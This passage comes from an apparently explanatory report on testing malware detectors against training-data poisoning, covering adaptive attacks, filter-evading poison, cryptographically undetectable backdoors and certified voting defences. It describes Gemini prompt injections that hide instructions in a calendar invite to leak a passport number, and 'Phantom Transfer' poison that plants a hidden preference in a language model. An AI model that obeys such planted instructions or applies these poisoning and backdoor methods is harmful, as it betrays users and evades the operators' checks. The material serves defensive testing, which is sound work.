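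Goel and colleagues suggest summarising such a plot by the smallest share of the poison the team must identify for the repaired model to come close to a model retrained without any of the poison. The threshold might be 90% of the retrained model's accuracy on the affected inputs. If the retrained model correctly classifies 90% of triggered malware, the repaired model has to reach 81%.

A random selection is convenient but unrealistic, because real filters are more likely to find conspicuous samples and miss subtle ones. The tester should therefore also try hiding everything from one account, or everything the pipeline's own filters missed. Some versions of the list should wrongly include clean files. In at least one drill, the team should receive only a misjudged file and have to find the poison on its own.

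The hidden samples also help keep the evaluation fair. Schoepf and colleagues choose the strength of their repair by watching how the model's classifications of the known poisoned samples change, because a real team has no better evidence. A tester who then judged the repair on the same samples would probably overrate it.

Even on hidden samples, a changed verdict is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that a model may do well or badly on deleted data for reasons unrelated to forgetting. A detector that was never trained on a disguised malicious file might still classify it as harmless. The tester should instead repeat the earlier comparison of malware with and without the trigger, adding the repaired model, and again include variations on the trigger and new files from the protected family.

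The tester also has to check each model on ordinary files, at the same false positive rate. Xin and colleagues tried a defence that looks for training samples the model learns unusually easily and then makes the model unlearn them. On one network, attack success fell to 0%, but accuracy fell to 50% on a test set that was half malware, so the detector was probably flagging every file.

The last check is to retrain the detector again. In the invented ransomware example from the test protocol, the training set contained 3,000 poisoned files after six updates, and the detector missed 64% of the chosen family, compared with 9% without poison. Suppose the team finds and deletes 2,400 of those files, then fine-tunes the current model on trusted data. The other 600 stay in the store, and no new poison arrives.

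| Stage (invented results) | Chosen family missed |
|---|---|
| Before the repair | 64% |
| After fine-tuning | 11% |
| After the next monthly retraining | 43% |
| Same month, never poisoned | 9% |

The repair would have passed a test that ended after fine-tuning, since the protocol allowed the detector to miss up to 20% of the family. But the next monthly model was trained on the stored data, which still included the 600 poisoned files the team had missed. In a pipeline that updates its existing model instead of building a new one, the effect might return more slowly, as the model trains on the remaining poison again. The tester should follow the repaired pipeline through several updates, ideally until the last poisoned file has left the training window.

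## What do such tests show about an attacker who adapts?

An adaptive attacker knows or learns about the defence and changes the attack in response. A fixed set of attacks gives only weak evidence about such an attacker, however many times the tester runs it. If a pipeline stays clean through several updates after a repair, it has survived the poison that the tester injected, but a real attacker who works out what the defence stops can inject something else and has good reason to.

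### Average harm and worst-case harm

Let h(a) be the harm that an attack a does, such as the share of the attacker's malware that the poisoned detector misses. If the tester uses attack a in a share p(a) of the runs, the test estimates

average harm = Σ p(a) × h(a)

An attacker with a budget B looks for the most harmful attack that the budget allows:

worst-case harm = max h(a), over all attacks a within B

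Average harm is a sensible measure for failing disks, because disks don't search for the failure that would hurt most.

Suppose there are 100 types of attack, and a filter stops 99 of them completely. The hundredth hides 90% of the attacker's malware. If a tester tries each type equally often, the average harm is 0.9%. But an attacker who knows the filter will use the hundredth type every time, causing the worst-case harm of 90%.

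Repeating the test mainly improves the estimate of the average. With 10,000 runs of randomly chosen types, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. But if the hundredth type is missing from the tester's list, 10,000 runs of the other 99 will average exactly zero, even though the worst case is still 90%. The confidence limits calculated earlier from failed attempts have the same weakness.

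If the list includes the hundredth type, a breakdown of the results by type will reveal it, so a test report should give the worst result as well as the average. But no list is complete. If each of the 17 features that Severi and colleagues could alter independently took only ten values, there would be 10¹⁷ possible triggers, without counting the attacker's choices of which files to poison and when.

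### Gaps that stronger attacks do not close

Better attacks bring the tester closer to the worst case, but a test can miss other things however good its attacks are.

A test on a replica can show that someone could plant a backdoor, but not whether someone has already planted one in the model now protecting customers. The tester knows the trigger used in the experiment but not one that an attacker has chosen.

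The result also applies only to the attack routes and components tested. If the attack team is allowed only to upload files, the result doesn't apply to false user reports. Testing the malware classifier alone can also give the wrong answer for the whole pipeline, as the drift-detector experiments by Yang and colleagues showed.

Finally, the result applies only to the version of the defence that the team tested. A new filter may block the worst attack found so far but let through another that the old filter stopped.

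### Poison designed around the filter

Some of the clearest measurements of how much a poisoner gains by adapting come from spam detection. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that remove unusual samples before training. One removed samples far from the average of their class, and another removed samples that a preliminary model fitted badly. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the filters.

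The researchers then designed attacks to evade the filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% on emails from the company Enron. On film reviews, a similar model's error rate rose from 12% to 29%. Filters that gave little protection against the new attacks would have passed a test that used only the older ones.

In simplified form, the attacker's problem is to

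maximise error(train(filter(C ∪ P))), with |P| = ε|C|

Here C is the clean data, P is the poison and ε is the attacker's budget, set to 0.03. Because the calculation includes the filter, the attacker discards any sample the filter would remove. The filter also learns what is normal from data that already contains the poison. One of the five filters removed any sample whose fifth-nearest neighbour was far away. It would catch a single strange email but miss a group of six nearly identical ones, because each has five close neighbours.

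Finding the best possible poison was too slow, so Koh and colleagues used approximations. The true worst case could therefore be higher than 24%.

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the training method and the test set. They argue that a defender should want protection even from such an attacker, and point out that someone who wants particular verdicts to be wrong chooses those targets and so knows them. The experiments covered only linear models and automatic filters, and a person might have noticed that the poisoned emails looked odd.

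More recent defences face the same problem. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a filter relies on a new difference between clean and poisoned samples, and a later attack reduces that difference while still causing harm.

### The record of defences against evasion

Research on evasion has a longer record of this kind. Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient to find the change to a picture that raises the model's error fastest. A defence can make these attacks fail by removing the gradient, randomising it or making it useless, even though altered pictures that fool the model still exist.

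*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks adapted to this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The paper notes that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas its designers have to show that no attack can succeed.

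Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all did so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then got around all 13 recent defences they studied, although the designers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an older defence without refitting it to their own. The successful attacks required no new technical tools. They were usually simpler, and often concentrated on the one or two components that provided most of the protection.

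Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. Their results also suggest that a defence's designers are not the best people to test it, even when they try seriously.

These results concern models that are already trained, where an attacker can try an altered picture and see the output almost at once. An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for the model to retrain, so each attempt takes longer. That limits attempts on the real system, but it doesn't stop the attacker from practising on a copy.

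### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same system

Google DeepMind has since automated part of this work for its Gemini language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed and adaptive attacks that hide instructions in outside data, such as a calendar invitation, to get an AI assistant to leak the user's passport number. The comparison is useful here even though prompt injection, unlike poisoning, doesn't change the model.

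The researchers used three automated attack methods against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced. For the fixed version, each method developed its attack on a model with no defence, and the researchers then tried it on the defended model. For the adaptive version, each method developed its attack with the defence switched on. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations of method and defence.

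In the other eight, the fixed attack did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search misleading feedback without making the model much safer, like the useless gradients in image classifiers. An attack developed on the undefended model avoided that problem and still worked when they transferred it to the defended ones. An adaptive attack can therefore fail because its search is poor. A tester should run both fixed and adaptive attacks and report whichever does more harm.

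### How researchers test backdoor defences

Adaptive tests are less common for backdoors than one might expect from the history of evasion. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

A test that considers an adaptive attacker can still be weak. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dated from 2021. Most papers used label-changing attacks and visible triggers, and only nine reported how well the attack was hidden. Over 73% of the defences were tested on one of two small, simple image datasets.

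Abad and colleagues also tested 16 representative defences themselves. On a much larger image collection, only one defence cut attack success to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between about 66% and 80%. Nearly all the others either left the backdoor working or ruined the model.

Their results also show why a team should keep simple attacks in its test after it adds adaptive ones. A defence that stops a difficult attack may still fail against an easy one. One defence let an old and very simple attack succeed 93.8% of the time on one of the collections.

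### When the defender knows the attack

In most adaptive tests, the attacker studies the defence. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instead gave some defences a full description of the attack. The poison was a set of ordinary-looking answers that taught a language model a hidden liking for a chosen person, country or religion.

The attack survived 11 ways of cleaning the data, one of which removed a random tenth of it for comparison. Even when given detailed information about the attack, filters based on unusual words or on another language model's judgement caught less than 6% of the poisoned samples, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. Rewriting every answer with a different model usually weakened the effect but did not reliably remove it. In one case, the share of test questions on which the model named its hidden favourite fell from 78%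 to 24%. A classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped the attack for one of four targets.

Unless stated otherwise, every training sample in these tests was poisoned, and the attack's strength depended on the share of samples poisoned rather than their number. The results therefore don't show that outsiders could do the same to a malware detector by uploading a few files. They are more relevant to a security team that fine-tunes a language model for alert triage on a dataset from a single outside supplier.

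Testing the finished model sometimes worked where filtering the data had failed. When Draganov and colleagues asked the models directly about their preferences, a second model flagged a problem in 100% of the tests on one poisoned model and 30% of those on a clean one. The method worked much less well when the hidden preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

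*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who trains the model can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In the paper's example, a company pays an outside firm to train a classifier. The firm keeps a secret key and returns a model that works well. With the key, the firm can reverse the model's verdict on any input by changing that input slightly.

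One of their methods uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever verdict the trainer wants. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them.

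A tester who can only submit inputs and read verdicts cannot feasibly find even one input on which this model differs from the original. The proof works for any classifier and assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who examined the model's internal structure might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce a triggered input without the key.

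Another method hides the backdoor even from someone who can see all the model's parameters and training data. It applies to certain simple networks that use randomly chosen numbers in their first layer. The trainer replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. For every efficient detection program D,

|Pr[D(clean model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

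D flags a backdoored model almost exactly as often as a clean one. The proof of the main version assumes that certain mathematical problems used in modern cryptography are hard to solve. The trainer can use the agreed training procedure and data and tamper only with the random numbers.

The theorem rules out efficient detection, but a company may still be able to disable a backdoor it can't detect. It could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. It could also add random noise to each input before classifying it, which disrupts only triggers that are small relative to the noise. Further training is less promising because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can build a network that ordinary gradient-based training leaves unchanged.

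An outsider who can only contribute data has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports part of that view with a proof about attackers whose secret rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned samples. If a training program can learn the rule from those samples, a defender with the same number of similar labelled samples can learn it by running the same program. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

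Kaneko tested this on four language models using lists of 16 numbers. In one set of runs, the secret rule depended on whether one number in the list was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In other runs, the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is very hard to learn. Both sides' models then scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

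In practice, the defender's main difficulty is getting labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried an existing method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. When a rule required three to eight phrases to appear together, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples with labels from this method as with labels from the true rule. For rules with ten phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

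The proof covers attacks that assign labels according to the secret rule, but not clean-label backdoors such as the one by Severi and colleagues. A team that trains its own malware detector may still find a hidden backdoor very hard to detect, but the 2022 theorem does not show that the search is hopeless. A company that buys a finished model from a supplier it doesn't trust is in a worse position, because no practical amount of testing can rule out a backdoor.

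### How limited are real attackers?

A security team might object that these experiments assume an attacker who knows almost everything and never gives up, while real attackers have limited knowledge, access and patience. The backdoor by Severi and colleagues, for example, became much weaker when they restricted what the attacker knew and could change. If a detector retrains monthly, an outsider can see the results of only 12 updates a year, and each attempt risks exposing the accounts used.

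However, an attacker may not need to know the defence. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker knew the model and its training data but not which defence was in use. The attacker maximised

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

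The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, while lower values give more weight to stealth. The researchers used a general measure of how suspicious the poison would look as the risk of detection, and did not fit it to any particular defence.

The researchers tried the attack against three existing defences. At α = 0.1, predictions were worse with most of these defences than with none. In one illustration, a method that keeps only the points its model fits best discarded several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. Making the attack stealthier reduced the damage done by each poisoned point, so the attacker needed more of them. The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, did better than the older ones against stealthy attacks with many poisoned points.

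Keeping a filter secret therefore gives limited protection if the attacker can guess that it looks for unusual data. The Bi-Iocane attack by Yang and colleagues also got past such filters without any knowledge of the detector.

Attackers can also learn by watching how a system responds. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) distinguish attacks adapted to a defence in advance from attacks that keep adapting as they run. They tested the second kind on image classifiers. The attacker saw only the final decision on each picture and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose what to send next. The attack got past a defence designed to spot long series of similar pictures, even when the defence gave no sign that it had rejected anything.

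Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that adapting helps the defender too. Their adaptive defence fully withstood an earlier adaptive attack. A poisoner would learn more slowly than the attacker in their study, because a poisoner gets feedback only after an update. Reacting to updates can still increase the harm, as the moving-average example showed.

Cost may not be much of an obstacle. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to develop a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini model. Their most efficient method generally needed no more than a few thousand queries. Practising poisoning costs more because each trial requires training a model, but an attacker can start with a small one.

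None of these experiments measured how patient criminals are. At least some seem to persist, judging by the large attempts on Gmail's spam filter and by malware developers who keep changing their programs until public scanners stop detecting them. It seems reasonable to test a limited attacker, provided the limits apply to what the attacker can do and see. The tester should still look for the most harmful attack within those limits. For example, a test can realistically restrict a team to 500 files a month, but it shouldn't assume that the team will always send the same 500 files.

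### Testing against a team that adapts

A stronger test replaces the fixed list of attacks with people who try to defeat the defence. It can use the same replica pipeline and trusted test data as the original protocol.

1. Fix the defence. Record the versions of the model, filters, labelling rules and alarms, and the rules staff follow when an alarm goes off. Do not change them until the search ends.
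2. Give the details to an independent attack team. It should receive the code and documents, and should not include anyone who built the defence.
3. Set the budget and access. State how many files and accounts the team may use, what it may change, which verdicts it can see and how long it has. If the real attacker would know less, repeat the search with less information.
4. Run the known attacks first, with and without adjustments. Then ask the team to write down why the defence might fail and test the simplest explanations.
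5. Let the team observe each update and try again. It should be able to return the replica to an earlier state, so that one failed attempt does not use up months of test data.
6. Repeat the most harmful attack with new seeds and new test files.
7. Report that attack, the failed attempts and the effort spent, including working days, training runs and queries.

The team should check that its search works. Athalye and colleagues recommend testing whether an attack with no limit on its changes always succeeds, and whether random guesses do better than the main method. For poisoning, the team could remove the limit on the number of samples. If even that does no harm, the attack code is probably faulty. Raising the limit should also never reduce the harm from the best attack, because the team can use fewer samples than the limit allows. If 1,000 samples do less harm than 100, as happened with some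 drift detectors, the most harm possible with a limit of 1,000 is still at least the harm done by 100.

The best of many results is partly luck, so the team needs to repeat the winning attack with new files and seeds to correct for this. Suppose the team tries 40 attacks that each hide 10% of malware, and measures each on 50 files. Chance alone will probably make the best one appear to hide about 20%.

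To illustrate possible results with invented numbers, suppose the company from the ransomware example adds a filter. The company still allows the detector to miss at most 20% of new files from the chosen family. Without poison, the detector misses 9%. Each attack may use 500 files a month for six months.

| Stage of the search (invented results) | Training runs so far | Chosen family missed under the best attack |
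|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the original test | 20 | 12% |
| After reading the filter's code | 60 | 31% |
| After watching updates and adjusting | 140 | 58% |
| After two more weeks | 240 | 61% |

The detector would pass the original test and fail this one. The company can now say that an attacker with this budget and access could make the detector miss at least 61% of the family. It can't say that 61% is the worst possible result. If the team has tried attacks a₁ to aₙ,

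max h(aᵢ) ≤ worst-case harm

The left-hand side is a lower bound on the worst case. It can rise when the team finds a better attack, but failing to find one does not establish an upper bound, which would require a mathematical proof. The small gain in the last two weeks may mean that the team is close to the worst case, or only that it has run out of ideas.

The same applies if the team finds nothing worse than 12%. The company could then report that, for example, three people with full access to the code spent 30 working days and 240 training runs without exceeding that figure. This is much better evidence than repeating the original attacks 240 times, but the designers of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also searched for a successful attack and found none.

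## Can mathematical guarantees cover what tests leave out?

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given verdict, or that none can cause more than a given amount of harm. It covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows the full defence.

### Voting among separately trained models

Researchers can prove such guarantees only for detectors simple enough to analyse, and most of the proofs rely on voting. Levine and Feizi (2020) gave an early version in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A hash function, which computes a number from a sample's contents, assigns each training sample to one of k groups. The pipeline trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every new file. Adding or removing one sample changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

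Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a file is malicious. Each vote the attacker turns shrinks the lead by two, so 14 poisoned samples could at most reduce it to 26 to 24. A fifteenth could produce a tie. In general, if one label wins by n₁ votes to n₂, the verdict survives any

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

additions or removals. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would reverse the verdict and 0 if not. Altering a sample that is already in the training set counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different group.

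The proof assumes that a single poisoned sample completely controls the model trained on it, so it holds for any type of model, including gradient-boosted trees. But the models must share nothing that the attacker can influence. If the pipeline calculates a filter, a feature scale or an alert threshold from all the data, one sample could affect every vote. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the samples and fixed the random seeds.

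On pictures of handwritten digits, the guarantee held for at least half of the test images even with more than 500 images added to a training set of 60,000. On a harder collection of 50,000 small photographs, it held for at least half with up to nine added images. Splitting the training data into more groups forces the attacker to affect more models, but it leaves each model with less data to learn from.

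*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is largely unavoidable. A learner that needs n clean samples to predict accurately can tolerate only about N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N, to within a constant factor. A detector that needed 50,000 files to work well could tolerate roughly a dozen poisoned files in a set of 600,000. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

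A constant factor can still matter a lot in practice. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its prediction. With this calculation, ten groups gave stronger guarantees than 1,000 in some cases.

A certificate gives no guarantee against an attack that exceeds its budget. Partition voting did not reliably stop the Bi-Iocane attack when Yang and colleagues tested it with only five groups. This doesn't contradict the proof, because even a unanimous vote of five models certifies against just two added samples, and the attack used more. Voting can also protect better than its certificate guarantees. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), a similar defence for language models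 cut the measured success of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

Partition voting also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this holds only if the trigger does not work on an unpoisoned model. Malware triggers can fail this condition, as the Windows trigger did in the repair experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

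### Certificates for a malware detector

In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) calculated certificates for malware detection on EMBER. They trained 1,000 neural networks, each on a "bag" of 300 files drawn at random from the training set. If 0.1% of the training set is poisoned, about 74% of such bags contain no poison. BagFlip also randomly changes some feature values in the bags to obscure whatever the attacker planted. For backdoors, it does the same to the file under test. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because 1,000 bags give only an estimate of the vote over all possible bags.

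The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and whose verdicts provably would not change with the given amount of poison. The results assume an attacker who can change any features of the poisoned files but not their labels, and who uses no trigger.

| Method | No poison | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags of 300, no noise | 82.7% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 61.8% | 0% | 0% |
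| Bags of 280, no noise | 79.1% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 68.5% | 14.7% | 0% |
| BagFlip, 5% of feature values changed | 79.2% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 62.0% | 30.4% | 0% |
| BagFlip, 10% of feature values changed | 78.2% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 41.2% | 11.6% | 0% |

A certified accuracy of 0% means that the proof no longer protects any correct verdict, though an attack could still fail. These budgets are not trivial, since 0.10% of a training set of 600,000 files is 600 files. The noise clearly helped only at 0.20% poison. It was more useful against an attacker who could change just one feature per file. Against that attacker, at 0.20% poison, the version with 5% noise certified 57.4% of files, compared with 14.7% for bags of 280 without noise.

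This protection reduces the detector's accuracy even when no data is poisoned. The detector then misjudged about a fifth of the files, an error rate no vendor could accept. Certified accuracy also combines missed malware and false alarms in one figure, so a team would need to calculate it separately for malicious and harmless files.

On EMBER, BagFlip could certify robustness to almost no backdoor poisoning. Its guarantee is therefore weakest against backdoors, which are also the attack that overall performance figures are worst at revealing. Zhang and colleagues add that methods based on random bags need a new set of models after a fixed number of predictions. A detector that classifies millions of files would have to retrain its models often.

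Certificates for backdoors have since improved, at least for images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) presents a general method that can combine limits on the number of poisoned samples, the size of each change and the size of the trigger. For models distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, certified accuracy against backdoors stayed above 45% at 2% poisoning, while an earlier method gave no useful certificate beyond 0.5%.

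Those attackers could make only small changes to each picture. In tests without a trigger, doubling the permitted change removed nearly all the benefit of limiting it, and malware authors can make large changes to a file. In the settings that BagFlip covers, the new method gives the same certificates, so it does not improve the EMBER figures above. Rose and Oprea also trained between 1,000 and 10,000 models for each vote.

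Some researchers are trying to certify a single model instead of a vote among models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for models that learn by gradient descent, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for standard, unmodified training.

### Voting across time

Wang and Feizi base their defence, temporal aggregation, on when samples arrive rather than on a limit to the number of poisoned samples. The pipeline trains one model on each period's data and keeps the latest k models, which vote on every file. Poison that began to arrive three months ago cannot have affected a model trained before then, however much there is.

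Let e be the attack's earliness, the number of periods from its start to the end of data collection. Only the latest e models can contain its poison. If A of the older models support the current verdict and B oppose it, the verdict is safe when

A ≥ B + e + t

As before, t is 1 if a tie would reverse the verdict and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are 24 monthly models and the last three are exposed. If the 21 older models vote 14 to 7, the verdict stands, because the result is still 14 to 10 if all three exposed models vote the other way. If the older models vote 12 to 9, the attacker can force a 12–12 tie, and the outcome depends on the tie rule. A detector that treats ties as malicious would still catch the malware, but an attacker could cause false alarms more easily.

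If an attack began 12 months ago, the 12 older models could only tie the vote, even if they all agreed. With 24 models, the proof therefore covers at most 11 months if ties favour the attacker.

Poison that stopped arriving long ago may still affect some of the older models, so Wang and Feizi proved a separate result for an attack's duration, the time from its first poisoned sample to its last. If each model trains on n periods of data, an attack lasting d periods can reach d + n − 1 models. With n = 1, poison from a single month reaches one model. If each model trained on 12 months of data, the same poison could reach 12 of the 24 models and force a tie. The method therefore works best with models trained on short periods, but many detectors use long training windows.

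Wang and Feizi calculated these certificates for news headlines, assuming that the data was clean. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, they could certify a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Training takes little extra compute, because the pipeline trains only one new model each month, but every model has to classify every file.

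The larger problem for malware detection is that old models vote on new malware. Suppose a new ransomware family appeared last quarter. The three newest models detect it, but the 21 older ones classify it as harmless. The ransomware passes by 21 votes to 3, and the verdict is certified because 21 is at least 0 + 3. Certification protects a prediction from change even when the prediction is wrong.

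An attacker who has been present for longer than the assumed period falls outside the proof.

Within that period, however, a vote can show that a suspected attack did not change a verdict, and no replica test can do that. The proof holds whether the models were trained on clean or poisoned data, so a team that suspects poison has been arriving for three months can count the existing models' votes without clean data for comparison. Any verdict that meets the condition would have been the same without the attack.

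### Attackers who watch every update

The voting proofs compare the detector with the one the pipeline would have trained without the attacker, and every sample that differs counts towards the budget. That count can grow quickly in a pipeline that learns from its own verdicts, because one planted file may change the model, which may then mislabel a thousand later files. An attacker who watches the updates can steer this process.

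Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, put a limit on the long-run harm from such an attacker. They describe learning as a repeated update

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ)

where θₜ holds the model's parameters and zₜ is the next sample. With probability ε, the sample comes from the attacker, who may choose anything from a fixed set of allowed samples. Otherwise it is an ordinary one.

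The attack is then a sequential decision problem. At each step, the attacker sees the current θ and chooses a poisoned sample, and the model randomly receives either that sample or an ordinary one. Each θ causes some harm ℓ(θ), such as the error on the files the attacker cares about, and the attacker tries to maximize the average harm over an unlimited time. A sample that does little damage now may be worthwhile if it changes θ in a way that lets later samples do more.

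Nobody can try every strategy, but the bound does not require it. Take any function λ(θ), which one can think of as stored-up future harm, and calculate

c = the maximum of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over every possible θ and every allowed poisoned sample. Here θ′ is the model after the next update, and E is the average over chance. In each step, the harm plus the expected growth in the store is at most c. Over many steps, the changes in λ cancel apart from the first and last values, so the average harm cannot exceed c. Every choice of λ gives a valid bound, and a computer can search for the one that makes c smallest. Mathematicians call this search the dual of the attacker's problem.

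The moving-average detector from earlier shows how it works. If the harm is θ and the detector accepts every normal value, setting λ(θ) = θ/η cancels the terms in θ and leaves c = εr, where r is the largest poisoned value allowed. With r = 3 and 5% hostile values, c is 0.15, the same level that fixed poison reached. An attacker who watches the updates therefore can't do more harm here than one who uses fixed poison. Moving poison reached 0.158 only because the filter moved with the average, whereas Bose and colleagues assume that the allowed set stays fixed.

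The theorem applies to any update rule of this form, but Bose and colleagues could calculate bounds efficiently only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. Neither case covers neural networks or tree-based malware detectors.

For averages with 20 features, they report that adding tuned random noise to the updates greatly reduced the error under attack. This is surprising because the update is linear and the harm is the squared error, so independent noise can only increase the harm the best possible attacker can do. The benefit may depend on the particular attack they simulated.

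The classifier experiments are more convincing. The researchers used pairs of image classes, such as handwritten ones and sevens, and poisoned between 1% and 5% of the samples. Two of their attacks used the model's gradient at each update to design the poison, and another flipped labels. The harm from the strongest attack always stayed below the certificate. They also trained a model to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or correctness. This model was vulnerable to attack when the learning rate and regularisation (which keeps the parameters small) were poorly chosen, and the certificates for those settings were also high. A team could therefore use the certificate to choose safer settings before deployment.

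The classifier certificate limits the hinge loss, a measure of error that is at least 1 for every misclassified sample. A bound of 0.2 on a set of malware would mean that the detector misses at most 20% of it on average. That average is taken over unlimited time, so an attacker who needs the detector to fail for only one afternoon may still succeed.

### Using proofs and tests together

For the same attacker and the same measure of harm,

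harm from the best attack found ≤ worst-case harm ≤ certificate

Suppose an operator allows the detector to miss 20% of a malware family. If the strongest attack tried hides 12% and the certified maximum is 40%, the operator doesn't know whether the detector is good enough. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could settle the question. A certified maximum of 18% would be enough, provided that the proof's assumptions hold in the deployed pipeline, which failure-injection tests can check.

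| Assumption | How to test it on the replica |
|---|---|
| Each sample reaches only one model | Train all the models with and without one added sample; exactly one should change |
| The attacker stays within the sample budget | Measure how many files a few ordinary accounts can get into training |
| Arrival dates are reliable | Submit files with false internal dates, and resubmit old files |
| Old models stay as they were | Correct an old label and check whether the pipeline retrains an earlier month's model |
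| Poison stays within the allowed set | Send samples just outside it through the real filter |
| The hostile share stays below ε | Measure the share that the attack team reaches when little other data arrives |

Late label corrections are easy to overlook. If an antivirus vendor changes its verdict on a year-old file and the pipeline retrains the model from the file's original month, an attacker who arrived last week may be able to influence a model that is safe according to the proof. The team can prevent this by leaving old models unchanged and giving the corrected sample a new date.

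The tester should also attack some certified verdicts, using no more poison than the certificate allows. For a file with a 40–10 vote, that means adding at most 14 poisoned samples and retraining. If the verdict changes, either the software contains an error or the pipeline breaks one of the assumptions. The team should not rely on any of its certificates until it knows which.
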